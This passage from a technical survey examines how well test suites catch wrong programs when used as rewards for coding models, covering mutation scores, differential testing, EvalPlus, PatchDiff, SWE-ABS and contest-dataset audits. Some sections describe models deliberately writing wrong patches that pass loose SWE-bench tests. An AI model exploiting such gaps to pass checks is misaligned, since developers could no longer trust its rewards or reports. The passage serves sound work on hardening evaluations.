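One example is a method in the Apache Commons Lang library that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. Java has several types of text object, and the buggy version returns false if the types differ, even when both objects contain "abc". A model given the fixed code wrote a test that expects true for this case, but when given the buggy code, it wrote one that expects false. Both tests run the faulty comparison, but the second passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code.

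Mutation testing doesn't apply when the original program contains the bug, because a test that exposes the bug fails on that program, and the tester would have to remove the test before creating any mutants. The developer of a training task faces this problem if the reference solution is wrong and a model writes the tests from it.

The experiment covers only Java methods, one style of prompt and models from 2025. The models' training data may also have included the developers' tests for Defects4J, which could raise detection rates. Zhao and colleagues argue that memorization can't fully explain the results, since the same model wrote quite different tests for the buggy and fixed versions of a method.

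### Ranking suites and certifying one

A correlation measures how consistently higher scores go with more bug detection, but not how much detection a given score implies. If three suites with mutation scores of 70%, 80% and 90% catch 35%, 40% and 45% of real bugs, the correlation is 1. It would also be 1 if they caught 70%, 80% and 90%, or 91%, 92% and 93%. A strong correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that a score is calibrated, meaning that suites with that score miss a known share of bugs.

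There is little evidence on how closely mutation scores match the share of faults a suite detects, and most of it is discouraging. The match was very good in the Space program that Andrews and colleagues studied, but poor in Replace, where the hand-written faults were much harder to detect than the mutants. Papadakis and colleagues fitted regression models that use mutation score, suite size or both to predict whether a suite detects a bug. The combined model did best, but they concluded that none of the three predicts detection well. If detection rises mainly at high scores, raising a score from 50% to 60% improves detection much less than raising it from 85% to 95%.

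How useful the scores are to a developer of training tasks depends on the decision. If the developer is choosing which model should write the tests for thousands of tasks, the average raw mutation score or branch coverage on correct reference solutions is a reasonable guide, because this choice matches the between-model comparison. Zhao and colleagues also report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.76 for both measures. Ignoring ties, this means that about 88% of the pairs of settings were in the same order when ranked by the score as when ranked by bug detection.

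Finding the loosest suites in a collection is harder. If one model wrote all the suites, the within-model correlations apply. If score and true strength follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.2, the higher-scoring of two suites is the stronger one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Dropping the lowest-scoring fifth of the tasks would raise the average strength of the remaining suites by only 0.07 standard deviations. Scores would be more useful if the suites came from several sources of very different quality, mostly because the scores would separate good sources from bad ones.

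Two test suites for the same task are easier to compare because they are scored on the same program and mutants. In the 2018 study, the top-scoring suites caught more bugs than other suites of the same size, so choosing the suite with the higher score is sensible, especially near the top of the scale. For 93 of the 231 Java bugs, though, the top-scoring suites had no significant advantage.

Before using a test suite as a reward, a developer might want to establish that at most 5% of a policy's wrong programs will pass it. An adjusted mutation score of 95% supports that claim for mutants of the reference, weighted equally, but none of these studies provides a way to convert the score into a pass rate for other wrong programs. To calibrate the score, the developer would have to collect suites with known scores, run the policy's wrong programs through them and measure how many pass at each score.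 Ruling a suite out takes much less work, because one surviving mutant that breaks the specification is enough.

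## Differential testing: comparing a program with a reference

In differential testing, the tester compares each of the policy's programs that passed the suite with a reference solution on new inputs. This examines the programs directly, so the tester doesn't need to convert a score into a pass rate.

### The procedure

1. Choose two programs that should behave alike.
2. Generate many inputs that both programs should accept.
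3. Run both programs on each input and record what happens, including errors and runs that exceed a time limit.
4. Normalise the outputs, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as timestamps or the order of items in a set.
5. Investigate the differences that remain. Each one may be a fault in either program, or both answers may be acceptable.

Since the reference supplies the expected answers, testing thousands of inputs takes little more work than testing ten. The comparison should cover more than return values. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) lists seven kinds of difference, including an error that only one of the programs raises and errors of different types.

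Finding no difference proves the programs equivalent only if the tester has tried every input. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, for the same reason that no tool can identify every equivalent mutant. Testers therefore rely on random or heuristic searches.

### Compilers, and votes among programs

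*An Effective Test Strategy*, a 1985 report from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, describes an early form of differential testing. The tester generates random sequences of operations and compares the program's behaviour with that of a simulation. When a sequence fails, the tester replays it exactly and repeatedly halves it to isolate the bug.

In the 1990s, engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used differential testing on C compilers. Compilers suit the method because several exist for the same language, and a valid program should give the same output whichever one translates it. Csmith, a later tool, generates random C programs to test compilers this way. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found with Csmith over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid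 programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

The second program can also be an older version of the first. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes this practice at Google, where engineers run both versions on the same input.

With three or more programs, the tester can suspect whichever program disagrees with the majority. Suppose three programs are each wrong on 1% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, two or more are wrong on only about 0.03% of inputs. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 1%. In a 1980s experiment at two American universities, 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same specification, and each program ran on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Voting is even less reliable for a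 function like the leap-year check, which has only two possible outputs, because any two wrong programs give the same wrong answer.

### Counting the wrong programs that a suite accepts

To measure a test suite, a developer collects programs that pass it, compares each with the reference on many new inputs, and counts those that differ. The fraction that differ estimates the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the suite never rejects a correct program, all the rejected programs are wrong, so the developer can also use the count of differing programs and the number rejected to estimate the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass.

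Suite B, which tests the years 2000, 1900, 2023 and 2024, accepts at least four wrong leap-year programs. The table shows how easily random years from 1 to 2400 expose each one. The calculations assume independent draws, so the same year can come up twice.

| Program | Wrong years | Chance that 100 random years miss it | Random years needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in place of 400 | 6 | 78% | 1,197 |
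| `y == 2000` on line 1 | 5 | 81% | 1,437 |
| False for every year after 2100 | 73 | 5% | 97 |
| Lookup of 2000 and 2024 | 580 | under 0.1% | 11 |

The variant with 200 in place of 400 differs from the reference on 0.25% of years, so the probability that none of n random years reveals the difference is 0.9975^n, which is still 0.08 for 1,000 years.

A comparison on 100 random years would catch 2.4 of these four programs on average, and one on 1,000 years would catch 3.8. Random comparisons therefore tend to undercount the programs that differ from the reference. Eleven random years are usually enough to catch the lookup, though. Random comparison works well against programs that are often wrong, however little their code resembles the reference, but it needs many inputs to find rare errors.

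### What zero differences in n trials shows

Suppose two programs disagree on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent random inputs show no difference is (1 − p)^n. This is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If n random inputs reveal no difference, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 years without a difference, the bound is 0.3%, which still leaves room for the variant with 200 in place of 400.

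The rule bounds the disagreement rate only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If an application calls the leap-year function only for years divisible by 100, the variant is wrong for 6 of the 24 possible years, or 25%. A developer who tried 1,000 years drawn evenly from 1 to 2400 and found no difference would have a bound that holds for years drawn that way, but not for the years the application uses.

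A generator can find rare errors much faster by concentrating on the values where a program's behaviour changes. If it draws only years divisible by 100, 11 years are enough to catch the variant 95% of the time, compared with 1,197 drawn from the whole range. But these years never reach the last line of the function, so they can't expose a program with 5 in place of 4 there. Drawing half the years from multiples of 100 and half from the whole range solves this. It takes 23 years to catch the variant, and at most about twice as many as drawing only from the whole range to catch any other faulty program. The guarantee is weaker, though. After n draws without a difference, the bound for the mixture is still 3/n, but the bound for years drawn from the whole range is 6/n, because only half the draws came from there.

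A submitted program can have boundaries that the reference lacks. For example, a submission might contain the line `if y > 2100: return False`, while nothing in the reference gives a reason to test years after 2100. A generator that analyzes both programs can choose test inputs on either side of that boundary.

### EvalPlus and the fall in reported pass rates

In 2023, most benchmarks for code-writing models had fewer than ten tests per task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system that added tests to the 164 tasks in HumanEval. EvalPlus first gave ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs for each task, and ChatGPT wrote about 30 difficult new inputs, called seeds. EvalPlus then picked seeds at random and changed them according to their type, for example by adding one to an integer or subtracting one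 from it, or by removing, repeating or altering items in a list. Unlike mutation testing, this changed the inputs rather than the program. EvalPlus added valid new inputs to the pool and could change them again.

The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764. The researchers corrected the reference solutions that contained mistakes, then ran the solutions to get the expected output for each test.

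In one task, a function had to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed the original tests, but the input [6, 8, 1] for both lists exposed the mistake.

Pass rates fell for nearly all of the 26 models. With one answer per task, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. The largest fall in any setting was 28.9% of the original rate. This relative fall estimates the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which for GPT-4 is 12.2/88.4, or about 14%.

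Liu and colleagues also looked for small sets of tests that would do nearly as well as the full set. They chose tests that kept the full set's branch coverage, killed the same mutants, or rejected the same wrong model-written programs. For the last criterion, they used programs from models other than the one they were scoring.

| Tests kept, in addition to the original ones | Average tests per task | GPT-4 pass rate | ChatGPT pass rate |
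|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Enough for the same branch coverage | 11 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Enough to kill the same mutants | 11 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Enough to reject the same wrong programs | 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
| Enough for all three | 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| All new tests | 764 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

Tests chosen for coverage reproduced about a fifth of the fall in each model's pass rate. Tests chosen to kill mutants reproduced 45% of the fall for GPT-4 and 38% for ChatGPT, and tests chosen to catch wrong programs reproduced about 80% for both. These results support using real wrong programs to choose tests, though they come from short functions and models from 2023.

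The 3/n rule, which would give 0.4%, doesn't apply to the 764 inputs because EvalPlus derived many of them from one another and they don't represent how anyone would use the functions. EvalPlus later extended MBPP in the same way to create MBPP+.

### PatchDiff and patches that pass SWE-bench Verified

It is harder to generate useful inputs for a whole repository, because a test may need a database or a chart and has to reach the code that the patch changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, developed a tool called PatchDiff for this. They collected 877 patches by three coding agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The reference for each was the developers' own fix. PatchDiff works as follows:

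1. Skip any patch identical to the reference, apart from comments.
2. Run the developers' tests and record which functions lead to the changed code. Keep up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
3. For each function, show a language model both patches, the surrounding code and examples of the calls that reach the change. Ask for ten test files that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
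4. If tests fail with both patches, ask the model to repair them, up to twice.
5. Discard tests that reach the changed code through other functions, then run the rest 20 times with each patch. Keep a test if it passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The tool found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%). Some of these would have failed the project's existing tests, but SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix modified. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) broke something, but 215 of the 260 differing patches passed.

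On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found 56 differences and two general-purpose test generators found none. This is weak evidence for directed generation because the two generators often failed to run. One produced tests for 40 patches and the other for only three.

Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 differing patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51. One wrong patch was meant to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when the user had turned automatic evaluation off. The patch removed the check in that mode, so SymPy would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. In eight of the 22 wrong patches, the fault came from a change that had no counterpart in the reference. Mutants of the reference would represent such changes poorly.

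If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests but weren't flagged by PatchDiff, which brings the share of wrong patches to about 11%. On this estimate, the agents' reported scores were too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. Treating every difference as an error would lower the scores by 17.3 points.

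Papers that cite this study sometimes confuse patches that behaved differently with patches that are incorrect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, give 29.6% as the share of passing patches that are incorrect, but it is the share that behaved differently. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, distinguish the two and warn that extending the sample's results to all 877 patches depends on the study's sampling assumptions.

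Two 2026 projects added tests to the same benchmark, guided by deliberately altered versions of the reference patches. Li and colleagues added 1,014 tests across 211 tasks, which reduced the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. *SWE-ABS*, by Yu, Cao and colleagues, strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had previously passed, from 30 leading agents. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Both projects tried to remove tests that demand details of the reference, so their rejections are a better guide to wrong patches than raw differences from the reference. Some rejected patches may still be valid.

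### When a difference is permitted

The leap-year specification covers years from 1 onwards. If a generator subtracts one from the seed 1, it produces the year 0, for which the reference returns True. Another program might raise an error instead, and neither would be wrong, because the specification doesn't cover year 0.

One remedy is to generate only inputs for which the specification determines the answer. The C language leaves the behaviour of some programs undefined or unspecified, so two correct compilers can translate them differently. Csmith avoids generating such programs because, according to Yang and colleagues, they would destroy its ability to find wrong code automatically. Liu and colleagues added contracts to 83 HumanEval tasks. A contract is a condition that an input must meet, such as `n > 0`. For the leap-year function, the contract `y >= 1` would remove the false alarm.

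Sometimes the specification allows several answers to an ordinary input, as when the task is to find any shortest route between two towns. The checker can then verify that the program's route is valid and has the same length as the reference's, instead of requiring the two routes to match.

Issue descriptions are often too vague for either remedy. One issue in Matplotlib, a plotting library, concerned an error when saving a figure. With an agent's patch, the saved figure loaded without its canvas (the surface it is drawn on), while the reference patch kept the canvas available. The issue didn't say whether the canvas should be available, so Wang and colleagues didn't decide whether the patch was correct.

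The problem is smaller when the comparison has a clear specification. Ye and colleagues generated nearly 4.5 million tests from the human-written fixes for bugs in Defects4J and ran them on 638 patches from 14 automatic repair tools. Researchers had manually labelled 381 of these patches as wrong, and the tests caught 274 of them (72%). The tests also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Ten of those turned out to be wrong, leaving six false alarms (2.3% of 257). Some false alarms came from inputs that the code wasn't meant to handle, and others from imperfect or optimised human fixes.

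Permitted differences matter most when a developer adds the new tests to a reward suite, because each difference can then cause a valid program to be rejected. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 differing patches, of which 4 to 55 may be acceptable, depending on the undecided cases. To reduce false rejections, Yu and colleagues ask a language model to find tests that demand incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message, and to rewrite them so that other valid fixes pass. Wu and colleagues report that SWE-ABS still found problematic new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

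A developer can also check a new suite against several correct patches for each task, as *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does. If the suite rejects one of them, it is probably too strict. This check depends on patches being labeled reliably as correct or incorrect. Wu and colleagues note that the labels come from each benchmark's official tests, so a valid patch that those tests reject is labeled incorrect.

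### Missing, wrong and unstable references

Without a reference solution, a developer may have only the buggy program to compare a fix with. Agreement with it is a poor test, because a good fix changes the program's behaviour. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) compare the order in which statements run before and after a patch. They expect a correct patch to change this order little on tests that already passed and a lot on tests that failed. For a new input, they guess whether the original program was right from how closely its run resembles those of the existing tests. On 139 patches, the method filtered out 56.3% of the wrong ones and kept all 29 correct ones. But Wu and colleagues report that it wrongly rejected 16 of 194 fixes written by developers (8.2%). Barr and colleagues point out that without an automatic oracle, a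 person has to judge the outputs.

When a fixed version of the program exists, it is a better reference than the original. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security vulnerabilities, compares each agent's patch with the reference fix on harmless inputs and separately checks that the vulnerability is gone.

Differential testing can also expose a wrong reference. Liu and colleagues found the mistakes in HumanEval's reference solutions by comparing them with new versions they had written. Of the 18 defective solutions, ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One defective solution, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because its programmer had left out brackets and Python evaluates `and` before `or`. An automatic comparison with this reference would count a correct program as wrong for accepting the 31st of any month that has one.

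Some programs give different outputs from one run to the next because they depend on random numbers, the time or the order in which parallel tasks finish. Fixing the random seed, normalising the output and repeating each test can all help. PatchDiff's rule, that a test must pass all 20 runs with one patch and fail at least once with the other, is only a partial safeguard. A test that fails at random in 3.4% of runs, whichever patch is in place, passes all 20 runs with a given patch about half the time, and so would meet the rule about half the time. Requiring a test to fail all 20 runs with the second patch would exclude nearly all such tests, but also real faults that appear only occasionally. Wang and colleagues reported two invalid tests in their sample, and both used inputs outside the program's intended range.

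Differential testing cannot detect an error that both programs share. If the reference and the submission both treat every fourth year as a leap year, they agree on every input. This is a particular risk when the same language model writes the reference and the submissions, since it may misread the task in the same way each time. A second reference written by another model or a person makes this less likely, but independent authors can make the same mistakes, as the experiment with 27 programmers showed.

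## Auditing a suite with known-wrong solutions

The most direct way to measure a suite is to run it on programs whose correctness is already known. An auditor collects right and wrong solutions to a task, runs the suite on all of them, and reports two numbers:

a = wrong solutions that pass / all wrong solutions

t = right solutions that pass / all right solutions

The value a is the false-acceptance rate for the collected wrong solutions, and 1 − t is the false-rejection rate. Papers on contest programming usually call t the "true positive rate" and 1 − a the "true negative rate".

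Both numbers depend on the collection. For suite B, a is 0 on the ten non-equivalent leap-year mutants and 1 on the four wrong programs it accepted in the last section. The labels also have to come from something other than the suite under audit, because labels taken from the suite would always match its verdicts.

### The wrong share among accepted programs

A developer who trains on a suite also needs to know how many of the rewarded programs will be wrong. Let c be the share of the policy's submissions that are correct. A submission is correct and passes with probability ct, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − c)a. The wrong share among accepted programs is therefore

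w = (1 − c)a / ((1 − c)a + ct)

Earlier, a suite with a = 0.2 gave wrong shares of 23% for one policy and 64% for a weaker one. Those figures are for the special case t = 1, while the table uses t = 0.98.

| Share of submissions that are correct (c) | a = 1% | a = 5% | a = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 49% | 79% |
| 30% | 2% | 11% | 32% |
| 70% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |

If a suite accepts 5% of wrong programs, about one rewarded program in nine is wrong when the policy solves the task 30% of the time, and about half are wrong when it solves the task 5% of the time. To keep the wrong share below 10%, the suite can accept at most 4.7% of wrong programs at the 30% solve rate and 0.57% at the 5% solve rate.

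The same arithmetic applies to the tasks within one training run. A policy whose submissions are correct 30% of the time overall may be correct 70% of the time on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones, and the wrong rewards will be concentrated on the hard ones. Rejecting correct programs also raises w, the share of rewards that go to wrong programs. With c = 30% and a = 5%, lowering t, the share of correct programs that pass, from 98% to 50% raises w from 11% to 19%.

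### Archived contest submissions

Programming contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder hold large archives of human submissions labelled with verdicts, but they rarely release the hidden tests behind those verdicts. Dataset builders therefore have to write their own tests, which they can check against the archived submissions and verdicts.

An early estimate, from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), is that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests in the datasets that existed then were wrong. The paper reports 4% for its own dataset, CodeContests, which has additional generated tests. It calls this a "false positive rate", but it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so it depends on the model that wrote them.

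In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited the CodeContests tests with archived submissions. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and kept the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each. The audit covered 1.72 million submissions and took more than 300 million program runs.

On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests accepted at most 10% of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of the incorrect ones. An auditor who looked only at wrong solutions would have rated these tests among the best in the dataset, but a policy trained on them would rarely get a reward for a correct program.

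There were two main causes. First, CodeContests had produced many of its tests by randomly altering existing inputs, and only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests met the constraints in the problem statements. For example, a problem may ask for an order in which to do some tasks, where some have to come before others. If the altered input says that A comes before B and B before A, no valid order exists, but whatever the reference solution prints is still stored as the expected output. Second, many problems have several valid answers, and CodeContests could recognise only the stored one.

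For the replacement dataset, CodeContests+, one language model writes a program that generates inputs for each problem, and another writes a program that checks the inputs against the constraints and reports violations so they can be corrected. A third program judges the outputs when a problem has several valid answers. CodeContests+ has over 80% more problems with both t and 1 − a at 0.9 or higher than the original does, even though it has only about 25 tests per problem and the original has 101. With 98 tests per problem, it has almost twice as many such problems as the original.

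*CodeContests-O* (2026) repeatedly revises tests based on how known solutions fare on them. It reports that the original CodeContests tests accept 18.5% of wrong solutions, the larger versions of CodeContests+ accept about 10.7%, and its own tests accept 9.1%. The CodeContests-O tests also reject 10.6% of correct solutions.

Such figures depend on what the auditor cleans up beforehand. *CodeHacker* (2026), for instance, removes invalid inputs from every dataset before comparing them. This fairly compares how well the valid tests catch mistakes, but it leaves out the effect of invalid inputs, one of the main causes of false rejection.

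The archive's labels aren't perfect either. An audit that relied on AtCoder's official verdicts would count buggy submissions as correct if AtCoder's tests had accepted them. The archived submissions also contain human mistakes, and a policy may make different ones.

### Wrong answers sampled from models

An auditor can instead sample solutions from language models and have an independent judge label them. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, with three models each writing ten programs per problem. Codeforces judged the programs for its own problems, and the rest were run on AtCoder's official tests. The paper also uses ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. It reports precision (1 − w) and recall (t). The table converts precision into the wrong share for the paper's generated tests, and its average weights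 four difficulty levels equally.

| Who wrote the programs | Wrong share, easiest problems | Wrong share, hardest problems | Wrong share, average | Correct programs accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5% | 44% | 21% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7% | 40% | 18% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 18% | 7% | 96% |
| Human contestants | 7% | 36% | 21% | 93% |

The tests were the same for all three models, but the smallest model's wrong share was three times GPT-4o's. A weaker model has a smaller c, so the formula predicts a difference in this direction. But the weaker model's wrong programs may also be easier or harder to catch, and precision and recall alone don't separate the two effects. He and colleagues found that 30.0% of the models' wrong programs failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of the human ones. A test suite with only small inputs would therefore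 catch a larger share of wrong programs in an audit with human submissions than when used as a reward for these models.

One of their examples is a program that adds up the distances from every node of a tree to the root by walking each path separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short and the program takes about a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it takes about five billion steps and exceeds the time limit. Random tests would almost never include such a chain.

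The HardTestGen pipeline targets such programs. It asks a language model to describe flawed solutions, then to write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail or run too slowly. For the smallest model's programs, the average wrong share was 58% with tests that the language model wrote directly, 35% after adding random inputs from generator programs, and 21% after also adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions. The share of correct programs accepted fell only from 92.3% to 91.7%. Generating the tests cost $0.23 per problem.

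With the existing CodeContests tests, 48% of the same model's passing programs were wrong, far above AlphaCode's 4%. Part of the gap comes from slow programs, which count as wrong here. He et al. report that 46% of passing programs in CodeContests are correct but too slow for the human-written tests, so the 4% evidently excludes them.

The way a researcher selects the wrong programs can make the audit uninformative. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sample solutions from a model and keep those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. If several programs fail the same tests, they keep one. They then show these nearly correct programs to a language model, ask it for inputs that would break them, and keep a new test if at least one of the programs fails it. Every program in this pool fails the existing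 suite, so auditing that suite with the pool would give a = 0. The pool is suitable for writing better tests, but to measure the original suite, an auditor needs programs that a second judge has identified as wrong, including ones that pass the suite. Zhang and colleagues do this for MBPP by looking for base-model solutions that pass the original tests and fail the ones from MBPP+.

Evidence is mixed on whether test suites with better audit results produce better trained models. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from CodeContests+ that had passed their audit. It solved 81.2% of medium problems on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, compared with 78.6% after training on CodeContests. The gains on easy and hard problems were about one point. In a study by He and colleagues, a smaller model trained with their tests solved 39.4% of 105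 problems per attempt, compared with 37.0% when trained with tests from TACO, another contest dataset, a difference of fewer than three problems.

But when Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on several kinds of tests, it scored 65.3% on LiveCodeBench with tests made by the HardTestGen method, 65.4% with CodeContests+ and 65.8% with tests a language model wrote directly. With their own tests and a modified reward, it scored 68.4%. Each group found its own tests to be the best, and differences of a point or less between training runs may well be chance.

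### Patches written to pass the existing tests

Archives and samples contain only the mistakes that people and models happened to make. To learn whether a suite has any gap, an auditor can look for wrong solutions that pass it.

SWE-ABS, the project by Yu and colleagues that strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests, does this in the second of its two stages. The first stage extends the tests to code they don't reach. A language model writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the reference. The tool then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched lines or depend on them, checks which of these ran, and prompts the model to write tests for the rest.

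In the second stage, a model writes altered versions of the reference patch that should still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference. If a version they judge to be different passes, the tests have a gap, and a model writes a test to reject it. A model also loosens the tests if they reject a version that the three models judge to be equivalent.

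| Tests added | Tasks on which a previously passing patch now fails | Average fall in agents' scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First draft by the model | 190 | 10.3 |
| With tests for unreached code | 198 | 11.3 |
| With tests against altered patches | 251 | 14.6 |

Most of the effect came from asking a model for more tests. Covering the remaining lines added eight tasks, and the altered patches added another 53. The gap between eight and 53 fits the evidence on short functions, where tests chosen to catch wrong programs reproduced much more of the fall in pass rates than tests chosen for coverage.

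One task asked for a change in how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The original test tried only a text password. SWE-ABS added a test with a numeric password, and 25 patches that had passed now failed because they didn't convert the number to text. The reference patch does convert it, but the request asks only for the new way of passing the password, so it is less clear that a correct solution has to.

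The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had previously passed. If every rejection were correct, at least that share of the patches would be wrong, since the new tests presumably still miss some errors. But the project had no independent label for each patch. Excluding the 53 tasks whose new tests were at first too closely tied to the reference, the tests rejected 1,683 of 11,041 patches, or 15.2%. Two of the researchers classified 100 rejected patches by cause and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

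Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent solved 45.9% of tasks, compared with 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, so hard tasks can also have loose tests.

Rajan audited test suites by running wrong patches against them, leaving the suites unchanged. In the June 2026 figures, a task counted as loose if any of Claude Sonnet 4's wrong patches passed its tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 14 of 49 tasks (28.6%) were loose. On R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training coding agents, 4 of the 16 tasks with usable results (25%) were loose.

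The samples are small. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, runs from about 18% to 42% for the first figure and from 10% to 50% for the second. These ranges assume random samples, but the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks come from only two of that benchmark's 12 projects. The effort also differed, because the model had three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and could see why its earlier patches had failed, but had only one attempt per task on R2E-Gym. After one round on SWE-bench Verified, nine of the 49 tasks (18.4%) were loose.

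These figures are based only on whether a patch passed the tests, so they would also include a patch that was meant to be wrong but happened to be acceptable. The 11 tasks reported earlier for the same attacker meet a stricter condition, since the patch that passed also behaves differently from the reference.

A developer also cannot use 28.6% as *a* in the formula for the wrong share, because it is a share of tasks, not of patches. If each attempt on a task had a 10% chance of passing, at least one of three independent attempts would pass 27% of the time. The figure shows that gaps exist and that a model can find them, but not how often an ordinary policy's wrong programs pass because of them.

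Rajan tried to connect the two with the results of 134 models and agents on the same 49 tasks. Within groups of tasks that human programmers had rated equally difficult, the average pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the 14 loose tasks than on the other 35. The reported 95% interval is 11.8 to 16.5 points, and 123 of the 134 models and agents did better on the loose tasks.

We would expect this gap if wrong patches were passing, but the interval is too narrow because every submission faced the same tasks. For a single submission with a pass rate of around 70%, the difference between 14 tasks and 35 others has a standard error of about 14 points, as large as the effect. Averaging 134 submissions reduces that error only to the extent that they succeed on different tasks. If the 14 tasks happened to be easier for models, nearly all the submissions would do better on them even with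 perfect tests. Difficulty clearly matters, because the gap was 25.6 points before Rajan adjusted for the human ratings, and those ratings may miss some of what makes a task easy for a model.

The paper is a preprint by a single author. Its strongest and simplest result is that a model found passing patches for over a quarter of the sampled tasks at a cost of about $6.

### Auditing the harness

A suite can have good inputs and still accept wrong programs because of a mistake in the code that runs the tests. Ray looks for such mistakes by fuzzing the checker, which means generating many deliberately wrong answers and recording which ones it accepts. Ray gives each answer to two checkers, one with known bugs and one that is stricter. An answer that the first accepts and the second rejects points to a bug.

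The code tasks were simple, such as reversing a string or counting vowels. In one sequence of experiments, the faulty harness accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring exact return values reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. Ray also tried 20 programs for four tasks similar to those in HumanEval. The faulty harness accepted all 16 wrong programs and the strict one accepted none, while both accepted the four correct ones.

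Ray planted these bugs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common such bugs are in real training pipelines. The strict harness's zero means only that it accepted none of the generated programs, so it could still have bugs. But the comparison takes little compute, needs no model training, and shows which fix removes which errors.

In a test of existing open-source checkers for other kinds of output, a checker for structured data rejected all 80 wrong answers, normally a perfect score, but it had failed to read any of them. The set contained no correct answers to show whether the checker could accept one. The CodeContests problems whose tests rejected nearly everything have the same defect, which an auditor can find only by including correct solutions.

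### Correct solutions that the suite rejects

Developers who find a loose suite usually add tests, and the new tests may be faulty too. Rajan had a language model write tests for 11 tasks that the audit had marked for repair. Another model first judged whether each test would catch the wrong patch, and by its judgement 10 of the 11 tasks were repaired. Rajan then ran eight of the 24 approved tests, and six failed on the reference solution. One of the six checked that a Django function turned HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the reverse.

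Rajan added a step that runs every new test on the reference solution before the model judges it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed. Each of those tests would otherwise have made the suite reject a correct program. With this step and further attempts to replace the rejected tests, nine of the 11 tasks passed the repair procedure.

Running the reference solution catches tests that are simply wrong, but not overly strict tests that the reference passes and other correct solutions fail. Coverage and mutation scores miss these strict tests too, since both use the reference as their only example of a correct program.

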